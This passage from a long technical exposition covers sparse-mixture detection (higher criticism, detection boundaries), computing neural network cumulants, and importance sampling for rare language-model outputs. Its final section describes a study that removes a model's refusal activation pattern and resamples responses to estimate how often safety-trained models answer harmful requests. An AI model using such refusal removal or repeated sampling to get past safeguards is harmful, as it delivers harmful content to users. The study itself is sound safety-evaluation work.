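| 6 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| 7 and above | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| All orders | 0.94 | 1.00 |

With a million readings, the signal at each order is less than half a standard deviation. The total over all orders is 0.94, and the error probabilities of any test add up to at least 0.37.

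As N grows, the total stays near 1, but the evidence moves to higher orders. In terms of β and r, the ratio at order n is

N^(1−2β)·(2r log N)ⁿ/n!.

When β exceeds 1/2, the first factor is a negative power of N, which shrinks faster than any fixed power of log N grows, so the signal at every fixed order tends to zero. Cai and Wu (2012) state in *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures* that most tests based on empirical moments have no power in this problem. The largest contributions come from orders near z² = 2r log N, so a test based on moments would have to use higher orders as the sample grew.

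The sum over all orders is close to N^(1−2β+2r). When r is less than β − 1/2, this sum approaches zero, so no test can succeed.

### The bend at β = 3/4

For β above 3/4, the sum over all orders overstates what tests can detect. It diverges once r exceeds β − 1/2, but every test still fails when r is between β − 1/2 and the true boundary. *Notes on Computational Hardness of Hypothesis Testing* explains that a rare event under the alternative can make the chi-square distance diverge even when no test can distinguish the hypotheses.

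In this problem, the rare event is a reading near 2z. The main part of the chi-square integral is the squared density of the rare component divided by the density of the bulk. Completing the square in the exponent gives

φ(x − z)²/φ(x) = exp(z²)·φ(x − 2z),

where φ is the standard normal density. The integrand is therefore a bell curve centred at 2z, twice as far out as the rare component itself. The largest bulk reading is about √(2 log N), and 2z exceeds this value once r exceeds 1/4. On the line r = β − 1/2, that happens at β = 3/4.

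For example, a million readings with β = 0.9 and r = 0.43 contain about four rare readings on average, with z = 3.45. The sum over all orders is 2.3, more than twice the total in the previous example. However, 95% of it comes from values above 5.26, and without them the sum falls to 0.12. About 81% of samples from this mixture contain no reading above 5.26.

The problem affects the high orders most. The variance n! of Heₙ comes from readings up to about 2√n in size. This bound equals the size of the largest bulk reading when n is about half of log N, or order 7 for a million readings. In the example, orders around z², or about 12, contribute most to the sum.

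Ingster's remedy was to truncate the likelihood ratio. *Distribution-Free Tests for Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures* (Arias-Castro and Wang, 2013) presents the method as a short lemma. The statistician chooses a cutoff that readings are unlikely to exceed under either hypothesis, sets the likelihood ratio to zero for any sample with a reading above it, and calculates the second moment of the truncated ratio. If this moment approaches 1, no test can succeed.

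With the cutoff at √(2 log N), only the part of the bell curve below the cutoff counts. For r above 1/4, this reduces the integral by a factor of about N^(−(2√r−1)²). The exponent of the sum becomes

1 − 2β + 2r − (2√r − 1)² = 2[1 − β − (1 − √r)²].

The exponent is negative when r is less than (1 − √(1 − β))², the upper branch of the boundary. *The Sparse Poisson Means Model* (2015) finds the same exponent for Poisson counts.

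The expected number of rare readings above √(2 log N) is about N raised to the expression in square brackets. For β above 3/4, detection therefore becomes possible only when some rare readings exceed nearly all the bulk readings.

Cai and Wu use the Hellinger distance, the integral of (√p₁ − √p₀)², to obtain the boundary without a cutoff. Where the bulk is much denser than the rare component, this is about a quarter of the chi-square integral. Where the rare component is denser, it contributes no more than its actual probability, so improbable values cannot dominate. Detection is possible when N times the Hellinger distance grows without limit.

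### Higher criticism

The likelihood ratio test requires the values of ε and z, which statisticians rarely know. Donoho and Jin developed an alternative from a story in John Tukey's 1976 lecture notes. A young psychologist runs 250 tests and is proud to find 11 significant at the 5% level, until a senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5. Tukey's "higher criticism" measures the difference between the observed and expected numbers in standard deviations, which gives about −0.4 here.

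Donoho and Jin extended the comparison from one significance level to all of them:

1. For each reading, calculate its p-value, the probability that a bulk reading would be at least as large.
2. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
3. For the i-th smallest, p₍ᵢ₎, calculate the score √N·(i/N − p₍ᵢ₎)/√(p₍ᵢ₎(1 − p₍ᵢ₎)). This compares the observed share of p-values up to that point, i/N, with the expected share.
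4. Take the largest score among the smaller half of the p-values, and reject the null hypothesis if it exceeds a critical value found by simulation.

Each score in effect counts the readings above one threshold. In their simulations, Donoho and Jin replaced 1,000 of a million bulk readings with readings from a component at z = 2.04. The expected counts for this mixture are:

| Threshold | Readings from bulk alone | Standard deviation | Excess from rare component | Excess in standard deviations |
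|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.04 (z) | 20,900 | 143 | 479 | 3.4 |
| 3.0 | 1,350 | 37 | 166 | 4.5 |
| 3.5 | 233 | 15 | 71 | 4.7 |
| 4.07 (2z) | 23 | 4.8 | 21 | 4.3 |
| 5.0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.8 |

The best threshold lies well beyond z. Half of the rare readings exceed z, but so do thousands of bulk readings, and random variation in their number obscures the excess. As the threshold rises past z, fewer readings of both kinds exceed it, but at first the excess shrinks more slowly than the random variation. For comparison, the best single Hermite average, at order 4, shifts by 3.5 standard deviations.

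For large N, the best threshold is 2z, which is also where the chi-square integral is concentrated. At that threshold, the excess in standard deviations grows roughly as N^(r−(β−1/2)). If 2z lies beyond the largest bulk reading, the best threshold is instead √(2 log N), and the excess grows as N^(1−β−(1−√r)²). Each exponent is positive exactly when r is above the corresponding branch of the boundary.

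Higher criticism includes every threshold, so the statistician does not need to know which one is best. Searching more thresholds makes a high score by chance more likely, but under the null hypothesis the largest score grows only as √(2 log log N), which is 2.3 for a million readings and 2.5 for ten billion. Above the boundary, the excess at the best threshold surpasses this level once N is large enough, so higher criticism detects the component for every combination of β and r where detection is possible.

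Simpler tests fail in part of that region. A test based on the largest reading requires r > (1 − √(1 − β))² at every β. At β = 0.6, this means r must be above 0.135, whereas the best possible test requires only r above 0.1. Fisher's method, which adds the logarithms of all the p-values, fails for every β above 1/2. Like a moment of fixed order, it averages over the whole sample, so the scatter of the bulk hides the few rare readings.

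In practice, the smallest p-value can produce a high score even in a purely null sample. In one such sample out of 100, it is less than about 1/(100N), which alone produces a score of about 10. Donoho and Jin (2014), in *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*, found by simulation that the critical value for a false alarm rate of 0.1% is above 30. It falls to about 5 when the statistician ignores p-values below 1/N. Ignoring them does not weaken the test in the limit, because the remaining thresholds still reach almost to √(2 log N).

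Ignoring more of the small p-values can ruin the test. *Asymptotics of higher criticism via Gaussian approximation* (2025) calculates the boundary when the test uses only some of the thresholds. If about N^η bulk readings lie above the highest threshold, their count varies by about N^(η/2). The whole sample contains only about N^(1−β) rare readings, so the test fails at every r once β exceeds 1 − η/2. Leaving out the low thresholds instead causes only a small loss of power, for β near 1/2.

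### How large the sample must be

Near the boundary, the excess grows so slowly that the limit can poorly predict results in real samples. For β = 1/2 and r = 0.05, inside the detectable region, Donoho and Jin calculated an expected score of 1.6 at the threshold 2z with a million readings. With ten billion readings it is 2.3, still below the 2.5 that chance typically produces.

*Debiasing Watermarks for Large Language Models via Maximal Coupling* (2024) reports similar behaviour in detecting watermarks, which are statistical patterns that a language model's developer builds into its choice of words. A watermark can be faint if few of the words carry it. The paper proves that higher criticism is optimal for detecting its watermark in the limit of long texts, but its experiments suggest that performance approaches this limit slowly.

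Detecting that some readings are rare does not show which ones they are. Near z, rare readings outnumber bulk readings only if r exceeds β, a stricter condition than the detection boundary. *Optimal Watermark Localization in Mixed-Source Large Language Model Texts* (2026) studies the harder problem of locating the watermarked parts of a text when only scattered fragments of the watermark survive.

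### An unknown bulk

If the statistician must estimate the mean and variance of the bulk from the same readings, orders 1 and 2 no longer provide evidence. In the example with β = 0.6 and r = 0.1, this reduces the sum over all orders from 0.94 to 0.52 for a million readings. For 10¹² readings the drop is only from 1.00 to 0.91, because most of the evidence then comes from higher orders.

*Detection boundary in sparse regression* (2010) proves a comparable result for regression, where a few of p possible explanatory variables have an effect. For β between 1/2 and 1, not knowing the noise variance leaves the boundary unchanged if the number of active variables times log p is much smaller than the square root of the number of observations. If that product is much larger, detection requires considerably stronger effects. *Adaptive estimation of the sparsity in the Gaussian vector model* (2017)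 finds that no test relying on the main body of the distribution instead of its tail can do as well with an unknown variance as with a known one, and that inserting an estimate of the variance into the usual formula does not work.

For their 2014 review, Donoho and Jin applied higher criticism to gene activity in two cancer data sets. In each, they compared two types of cancer, calculated a score for every gene, and standardised the scores using their overall mean and standard deviation. For the 3,571 genes in the leukaemia data, simulations from a normal bulk gave a p-value of about 0.00005 for the presence of any real difference. Shuffling the original data, which doesn't require assuming a normal bulk, gave much weaker evidence, with a p-value of about 0.01.

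Dependence between readings is one reason for such a discrepancy. *Empirical Null Estimation via Adaptive Shifting and Tail Reconstruction* (2026) considers readings that each follow a standard normal distribution but share a random factor. Within a single experiment, this factor can change the shape of the whole bulk, so the statistician has to estimate the bulk from the data. If only the bulk's scale is unknown, the statistician can use the test in *Testing Homogeneity in a heteroscedastic contaminated normal mixture* (2025), whose result doesn't change when all the readings are multiplied by a constant.

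Arias-Castro and Wang assume only that the bulk is symmetric about zero and that all the rare readings are shifted in the same direction. They sort the readings by absolute value, from largest to smallest, and add up the signs. In a symmetric bulk, plus and minus signs are equally likely, so the sum of the first k signs has a standard deviation of √k. A rare component on the right produces too many plus signs near the start of the list. A test based on the largest value of the sum divided by √k attains the same boundary as higher criticism. The test is unsuitable for rare readings on both sides, which can leave the mixture symmetric.

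### Other distributions

If the rare component has a variance s² different from 1, the boundary changes. Cai and Wu give the branches as

r = (2 − s²)(β − 1/2) for 1/2 < β ≤ 1 − s²/4 and s² < 2
r = (1 − s√(1 − β))² otherwise, or zero when s√(1 − β) exceeds 1.

The first branch disappears at s² = 2, where the chi-square distance becomes infinite. Tukey's contaminated normal, with s = 3 and no offset, is well beyond this point. Each Hermite average has a finite signal-to-noise ratio, but the squared ratio grows more than 50-fold from order 4 to order 6, and the sum over all orders diverges for any ε above zero. The actual detection limit is β = 8/9, or about five readings in a million from the wide component. *The Sparse Variance Contamination Model* (2018) proves that higher criticism reaches this limit for components of this kind.

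The best threshold also depends on the tail of the bulk. Donoho and Jin found that it is z when the bulk has exponential tails on both sides. Raising the threshold above z does not help, because beyond z the densities of the bulk and the rare component fall at the same rate.

When the bulk has power-law tails, as stock returns may, higher criticism no longer attains the boundary, but Arias-Castro and Ying (2018) prove in *Detection of Sparse Mixtures* that a scan statistic does. The scan statistic checks whether any interval contains too many readings, whereas higher criticism counts all readings above a threshold. With a power-law tail, many bulk readings lie far beyond the rare component, and random variation in their number can hide a cluster that stands out within a short interval.

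Recent work also extends the theory to related problems. *Sharp minimax risks and phase transitions in sparse submatrix detection* (2026) considers the search for a small block of elevated entries in a large noisy matrix. It uses truncation to study how small the errors can be above the boundary, where the ordinary chi-square bound gives no information. The truncation removes events about as improbable as the error being bounded. *Multiclass Classification with Rare Useful Features* (2026) uses higher criticism to select the few measurements that help sort objects into many classes, and finds a boundary that depends on how fast the number of classes grows.

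## Neural network outputs: computing cumulants instead of sampling them

A neural network's output is a fixed function of its input. A researcher who has the network's parameters and knows the distribution of the inputs can, in principle, calculate the output's cumulants without running the network. Physicists counting protons and economists studying share prices have to work from samples because they don't know the formula that produced their data.

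### Passing cumulants through a network

The multilayer perceptron is one of the simplest neural networks. It passes a list of numbers through several layers of units called neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a fixed function to it. A common choice is the ReLU, which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. The number of neurons in a layer is the network's width, w.

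The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety group, proposed cumulant propagation in an appendix to *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022). The method starts from the cumulants of the input, uses the weights to find those of the first layer, and continues layer by layer. Neurons in the same layer depend on one another, so the method needs joint cumulants, which extend covariance to more than two variables. The joint cumulant of n copies of X is the ordinary cumulant κₙ(X).

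Weighted sums are the easy step. For Z = aX + bY, the third cumulant is

κ₃(Z) = a³κ₃(X) + 3a²b·κ(X, X, Y) + 3ab²·κ(X, Y, Y) + b³κ₃(Y).

If X and Y are independent, the two middle terms vanish, which leaves the usual rules for adding and rescaling.

The ReLU step is harder, because even the mean of a ReLU's output depends on the whole distribution of its input. The method sets every cumulant it does not track to zero, so if it tracks only means and covariances, it treats each weighted sum as Gaussian and can use standard integrals. For example, a weighted sum with mean 0 and variance 2 gives a ReLU output with mean 0.564 and variance 0.682, and the next layer starts from these values.

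### Wide networks with random weights

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) analyses the error introduced by setting cumulants to zero, for networks with random weights. The task is to estimate the average output of one particular network, given its weights. The inputs are independent standard Gaussians, and each weight is drawn from a Gaussian with variance 2/w.

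The error shrinks as the network gets wider because the discarded cumulants shrink, for the same reason that sums of many independent variables are nearly Gaussian. Each weighted sum has w terms, with weights of about 1/√w. If the terms were independent, its n-th cumulant would be of order w·(1/√w)ⁿ, which is 1/w at order 4 and 1/w² at order 6. A network with a single hidden layer has no error, because weighted sums of Gaussian inputs are exactly Gaussian.

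The 2022 procedure needed two corrections before it could compete with sampling. For two different neurons with mean-zero inputs Zᵢ and Zⱼ, the covariance of the ReLU outputs is about a quarter of the covariance of the inputs. This approximation leaves out terms with higher powers of the input covariance, which are small in wide networks because that covariance is only about 1/√w. For a single neuron, the same approximation gives a variance of 0.5 instead of the 0.682 in the example above, an error of 27% that does not shrink with width. Wu and colleagues therefore calculated such terms separately. When the highest tracked order was odd, they also kept one number summarising the cumulants of the next order. Without these two changes, the error stopped falling as the width grew.

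When the method tracks cumulants up to order r, its mean squared error falls as 1/wʳ, where w is the network's width. Wu and colleagues proved this for networks with a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions instead of the ReLU. To reach a small mean squared error δ², sampling takes about w²/δ² operations, while the fastest version of their method takes about w/δ².

They tested the method on ReLU networks with widths of up to 256, using 17 billion samples per network as the reference. With four hidden layers at width 256, the best versions sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the operations. With two hidden layers, the advantage was around 1,000-fold. With eight, the fourth-order version was worse than sampling. The error appears to grow as the r-th power of depth divided by width, whereas the error of sampling does not grow with depth.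 In narrow networks, tracking more orders could make the estimate worse. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The method often took longer to run than sampling because much of the code was not optimised.

### Probabilities far below 1/N

Wu and colleagues also estimated small probabilities by replacing the last ReLU with a function that returns 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so that the average output is the probability of exceeding 3. The third-order version of their method used about as many operations as running the network on 5,695 samples, and its relative error was under 30% for probabilities of about 1 in 570,000. An event that rare occurs an average of 0.01 times in 5,695 samples, so sampling has a relative error of about 1,000%, compared with 100% for always guessing zero.

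The two methods differ so much because the third-order version never has to observe the event. It infers the tail from the lower cumulants, and sampling can estimate those too. For a nearly Gaussian variable with mean 0 and variance 1, a small error η in the m-th cumulant changes the probability of exceeding x by about

η·φ(x)·Heₘ₋₁(x)/m!,

where φ is the standard normal density. At x = 4.6 the probability is 2·10⁻⁶, roughly a hundredth of 1/N in the experiment. If an experimenter estimated the cumulants from 5,695 samples, their standard errors would have these effects:

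| Order m | Standard error of the cumulant | Resulting error in the probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.013 | 6% |
| 2 | 0.019 | 21% |
| 3 | 0.032 | 52% |
| 4 | 0.065 | 109% |

Sampling the first three cumulants and extrapolating is far better than counting events, but error in the third cumulant alone can put the answer off by half. Wu and colleagues found that this hybrid did better than extrapolating from the mean and variance, but worse than computing all the cumulants from the weights. Computing them from the weights remained the best method until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times smaller than 1/N. Below that, no method did much better than guessing zero.

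The rare events in this test lie in the far tail of a nearly Gaussian bulk, and the low-order cumulants largely determine the shape of that bulk. The test included no separate rare component.

### What an exact calculation can miss

A computed cumulant has no sampling variance, so repeating the calculation gives the same number. The remaining error comes from truncation, which sets some cumulants to zero. For a given network, running the calculation longer at the same order does not reduce this error.

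Even perfect values at low orders leave room for a rare component. Consider a variable that takes only three values:

| Value | Probability |
|---|---|
| −1.096 | 0.4502 |
| 0.894 | 0.5496 |
| 10 | 0.0002 |

Its first four moments are 0, 1, 0 and 3, the same as those of a standard Gaussian, so its third and fourth cumulants are zero. Yet one reading in 5,000 lies ten standard deviations from the mean. That value contributes 2 to the fourth moment, and the other two values, which have no tails, contribute only 1. The distribution first differs from a Gaussian in its fifth cumulant, which is 19.6 instead of zero.

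The moments do limit how much weight can lie far away. If a distribution has the same moments as a standard Gaussian through order 2k, Markov's inequality limits the probability of a reading beyond z on either side to at most

(2k − 1)!!/z²ᵏ,

where (2k − 1)!! = 1·3·5·…·(2k − 1) is the Gaussian's moment of order 2k.

| Moments match through order | Largest weight beyond z = 10 | Largest weight beyond z = 5 |
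|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3·10⁻⁴ | 5·10⁻³ |
| 6 | 1.5·10⁻⁵ | 1·10⁻³ |
| 8 | 1·10⁻⁶ | 3·10⁻⁴ |
| 10 | 1·10⁻⁷ | 1·10⁻⁴ |

The three-valued example has two thirds of the weight that the bound allows at order 4, so the bound can't be tightened much. Wu and colleagues stopped at order 4, but ruling out a share of clearly less than one in a million at z = 10 requires a calculation that is exact through order 10. For a layer of 256 neurons, the joint cumulants of order 10 fill a table with about 10²⁴ entries, many of them equal by symmetry.

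A researcher who knows that the bulk is Gaussian can draw stronger conclusions, because any excess in κₙ must come from the rare component. An error of η in the computed cumulant hides any share below about η/Δⁿ. With Δ = 10 and σ = 1, an error of 0.01 at order 4 hides shares up to 10⁻⁶, while an error of 1 at order 8 hides only shares up to 10⁻⁸. Larger errors are therefore acceptable at high orders, provided that the calculation includes those orders.

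An estimate that uses only low-order cumulants can miss the rare component's signal entirely. For a Gaussian bulk with ε = 10⁻⁶ and Δ = 10, the rare component hardly changes the first three cumulants, and the probability of exceeding 8 estimated from them is about 7·10⁻¹⁶. The true probability is just under 10⁻⁶, more than a billion times larger.

### Trained networks

In a wide random network, every output is a sum of many small contributions, which keeps the high cumulants small. But if the network learns during training to respond to one uncommon kind of input in a completely different way, its output becomes a mixture, whose high cumulants need not be small.

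ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, a summary of the 2026 results, acknowledges that the method starts from a Gaussian approximation and tracks the lowest-order deviations from it, while in a trained network specific higher-order deviations can matter much more. ARC proposes giving the algorithm extra "advice" about which deviations to track and updating this advice with every training step. The proposal is based on what ARC's *Competing with sampling* calls the matching sampling principle. This is the conjecture that a calculation from the weights can always do at least as well as sampling if it can also use information about how training produced those weights.

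There is little evidence from trained networks so far. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random one of width 16. The result was slightly worse than ordinary training with a comparable number of operations. They suggest that the accuracy guarantees may no longer apply once training has changed the weights. Truncation could also have hurt the result, since its bias can push every training step in the same direction, while the random errors of sampling partly cancel.

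In June 2026 ARC announced a contest to improve the estimates for random networks, writing that its methods break down as depth grows and that even tiny trained networks are challenging. The contest began with networks of eight hidden layers, each 256 wide. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the later phase uses networks 1,024 wide and 16 deep, and submissions close on 17 October 2026.

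### Sampling from a reweighted distribution

The other way to avoid waiting for rare readings is to draw from a distribution in which they are common and then correct for the change. This is called importance sampling. One general recipe multiplies the original density by exp(tx) and rescales it so that the total probability is 1. For a bulk and a shifted copy, the rare share rises from ε to

ε·exp(tΔ)/(1 − ε + ε·exp(tΔ)).

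It reaches one half at t = log((1 − ε)/ε)/Δ, which is also the real part of the generating function's nearest zeros.

With ε = 10⁻⁶, Δ = 10 and a Gaussian bulk with σ = 1, this happens at t = 1.38. The reweighting also moves both components to the right by t, so half of the new readings scatter around 1.38 and half around 11.38. To estimate the original probability of a reading above 6, which is almost exactly ε, the experimenter gives each reading x above 6 the weight M(t)·exp(−tx) and every other reading the weight zero, then averages the weights. About 1,350 readings are enough for a relative error of 10%, compared with 100 million from the original distribution.

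Too much reweighting increases the number of readings needed, to about 1.7 million at t = 3, even though nearly every reading then comes from the rare component. The rare readings now centre on 13, whereas in the original distribution they centre on 10. Readings near 10 and below are scarce in the new sample and carry very large weights, so the estimate again depends on a few observations.

The method also requires fresh readings from the new distribution, because reweighting an existing sample that contains no rare readings cannot produce any. A researcher testing a neural network can get these readings by choosing the inputs, whereas a physicist cannot choose which collisions occur.

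### Searching for rare outputs of language models

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) compared importance sampling with extrapolation on three small language models. A language model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a score called a logit. The rare event was a particular token receiving the highest logit when the input was a string of random tokens. They used 4.3 billion random inputs per case to select target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method could then run the model only about 65,000 times, so direct sampling would produce the rare event less than once on average.

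Two of the methods used importance sampling. They reweighted the inputs by exp(s/T), where s measures how strongly an input favours the target token. T is an adjustable constant, and 1/T corresponds to t. The first method chose each input token independently. The second allowed for interactions between tokens and did better on the larger models.

The other two methods extrapolated from ordinary inputs. One fitted a Gaussian to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit, and was barely better than assigning the same probability to every token. The other split the model's final activations into two uncorrelated parts and treated them as independent. It paired every first part with every second part, which turned N samples into N² artificial ones. This method was more accurate than the Gaussian fit but less accurate than both importance sampling methods.

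However, importance sampling has to find at least one input that triggers the event. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a function that scrambles any input into 256 bits. Finding an input that produces a chosen output is computationally infeasible, so importance sampling would return zero. Treating the output as random gives a sensible probability estimate of 2⁻²⁵⁶.

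The same failure occurs in ordinary language models. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, report that for the rarest tokens, importance sampling often finds no triggering input and returns zero. The 2024 comparison reduced this problem by adjusting each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which are unknown in practice. Parulekar and Liu also found that the pairing method tends to overestimate rare events. The method treats uncorrelated parts as independent, but independence requires every higher joint cumulant between them to be zero, not just their covariance. Ignoring those higher cumulants introduces a truncation error.

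### Harmful responses from safety-trained models

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) reweights the model's responses and leaves its inputs unchanged. Language models usually choose tokens at random according to their scores, so a model can refuse a request many times and then answer it harmfully. The paper tests five models trained to refuse harmful requests on 313 such requests, and uses another model to judge the responses. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When it generated 10,000 random responses to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

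To estimate these probabilities with fewer responses, Angell and colleagues made a copy of each model that refuses less often by removing part of a pattern in the model's activations associated with refusal. They drew responses from the copy and weighted each harmful one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. On average, this gives the original model's rate of harmful responses.

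Weakening the copy's refusals produces more harmful responses, but it also moves the copy further from the original and makes the weights more variable. To limit this, the team mixed the copy's token probabilities with the original's and switched to the original after the first few tokens. They tuned all three settings on a tenth of the requests and used one combination for the rest.

The mixing ensures the copy can produce every response the original can. If the original makes up a share α of the mixture, each token multiplies the weight by at most 1/α. This limit alone is useless for long responses, since α = 0.5 allows a weight of 2¹⁰⁰ after 100 tokens. If the original generates every token after the tenth, those tokens have the same probability under both models, so the weight is at most 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

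The estimates agreed with direct sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer responses. According to Angell and colleagues, 500 responses are enough to estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴, although that many direct samples would contain only 0.05 harmful responses on average. The comparison is less convincing at 10⁻⁴ than at higher probabilities. The reference sample had 10,000 direct responses per request, which at 10⁻⁴ contain one harmful response on average and give a relative error of 100%. The team also left out requests with no harmful responses in the reference sample. At 10⁻³, the relative error is 32%, which is small enough for a useful check.

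Some estimates are too small to confirm by direct sampling. For one request, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Phi-4 was 5·10⁻¹², but it was 1.5·10⁻³ for a reworded version with the same meaning. The probability for a single wording is therefore a poor guide to how often users would receive harmful answers.

An altered copy can also almost never produce a type of harmful response that the original produces occasionally. Most samples from the copy will then contain no responses of that type, so the estimate will usually be too low, with a small estimated error, although the average over enough repetitions would still be correct. Sampling more responses does not remove errors made by the judging model.

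Making such a copy requires access to the model's weights. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, avoid this requirement by estimating the rare event's probability in stages. They generate random prompts, keep a fixed fraction with the most severe responses, and search near those prompts for others whose responses are at least as severe. They repeat this and multiply the fractions kept. If each stage keeps a tenth of the prompts, six stages reach 10⁻⁶. They applied the method to excessively long responses in 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with as few as 200 evaluations. The resulting probabilities apply to their artificial prompts and do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in normal use.

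The method needs responses of intermediate severity to guide the search. Length varies by degree, so a fairly long response can lead to a longer one. If a behaviour appears either fully or not at all, the early stages cannot select for it, and the search has to find the first example by chance.
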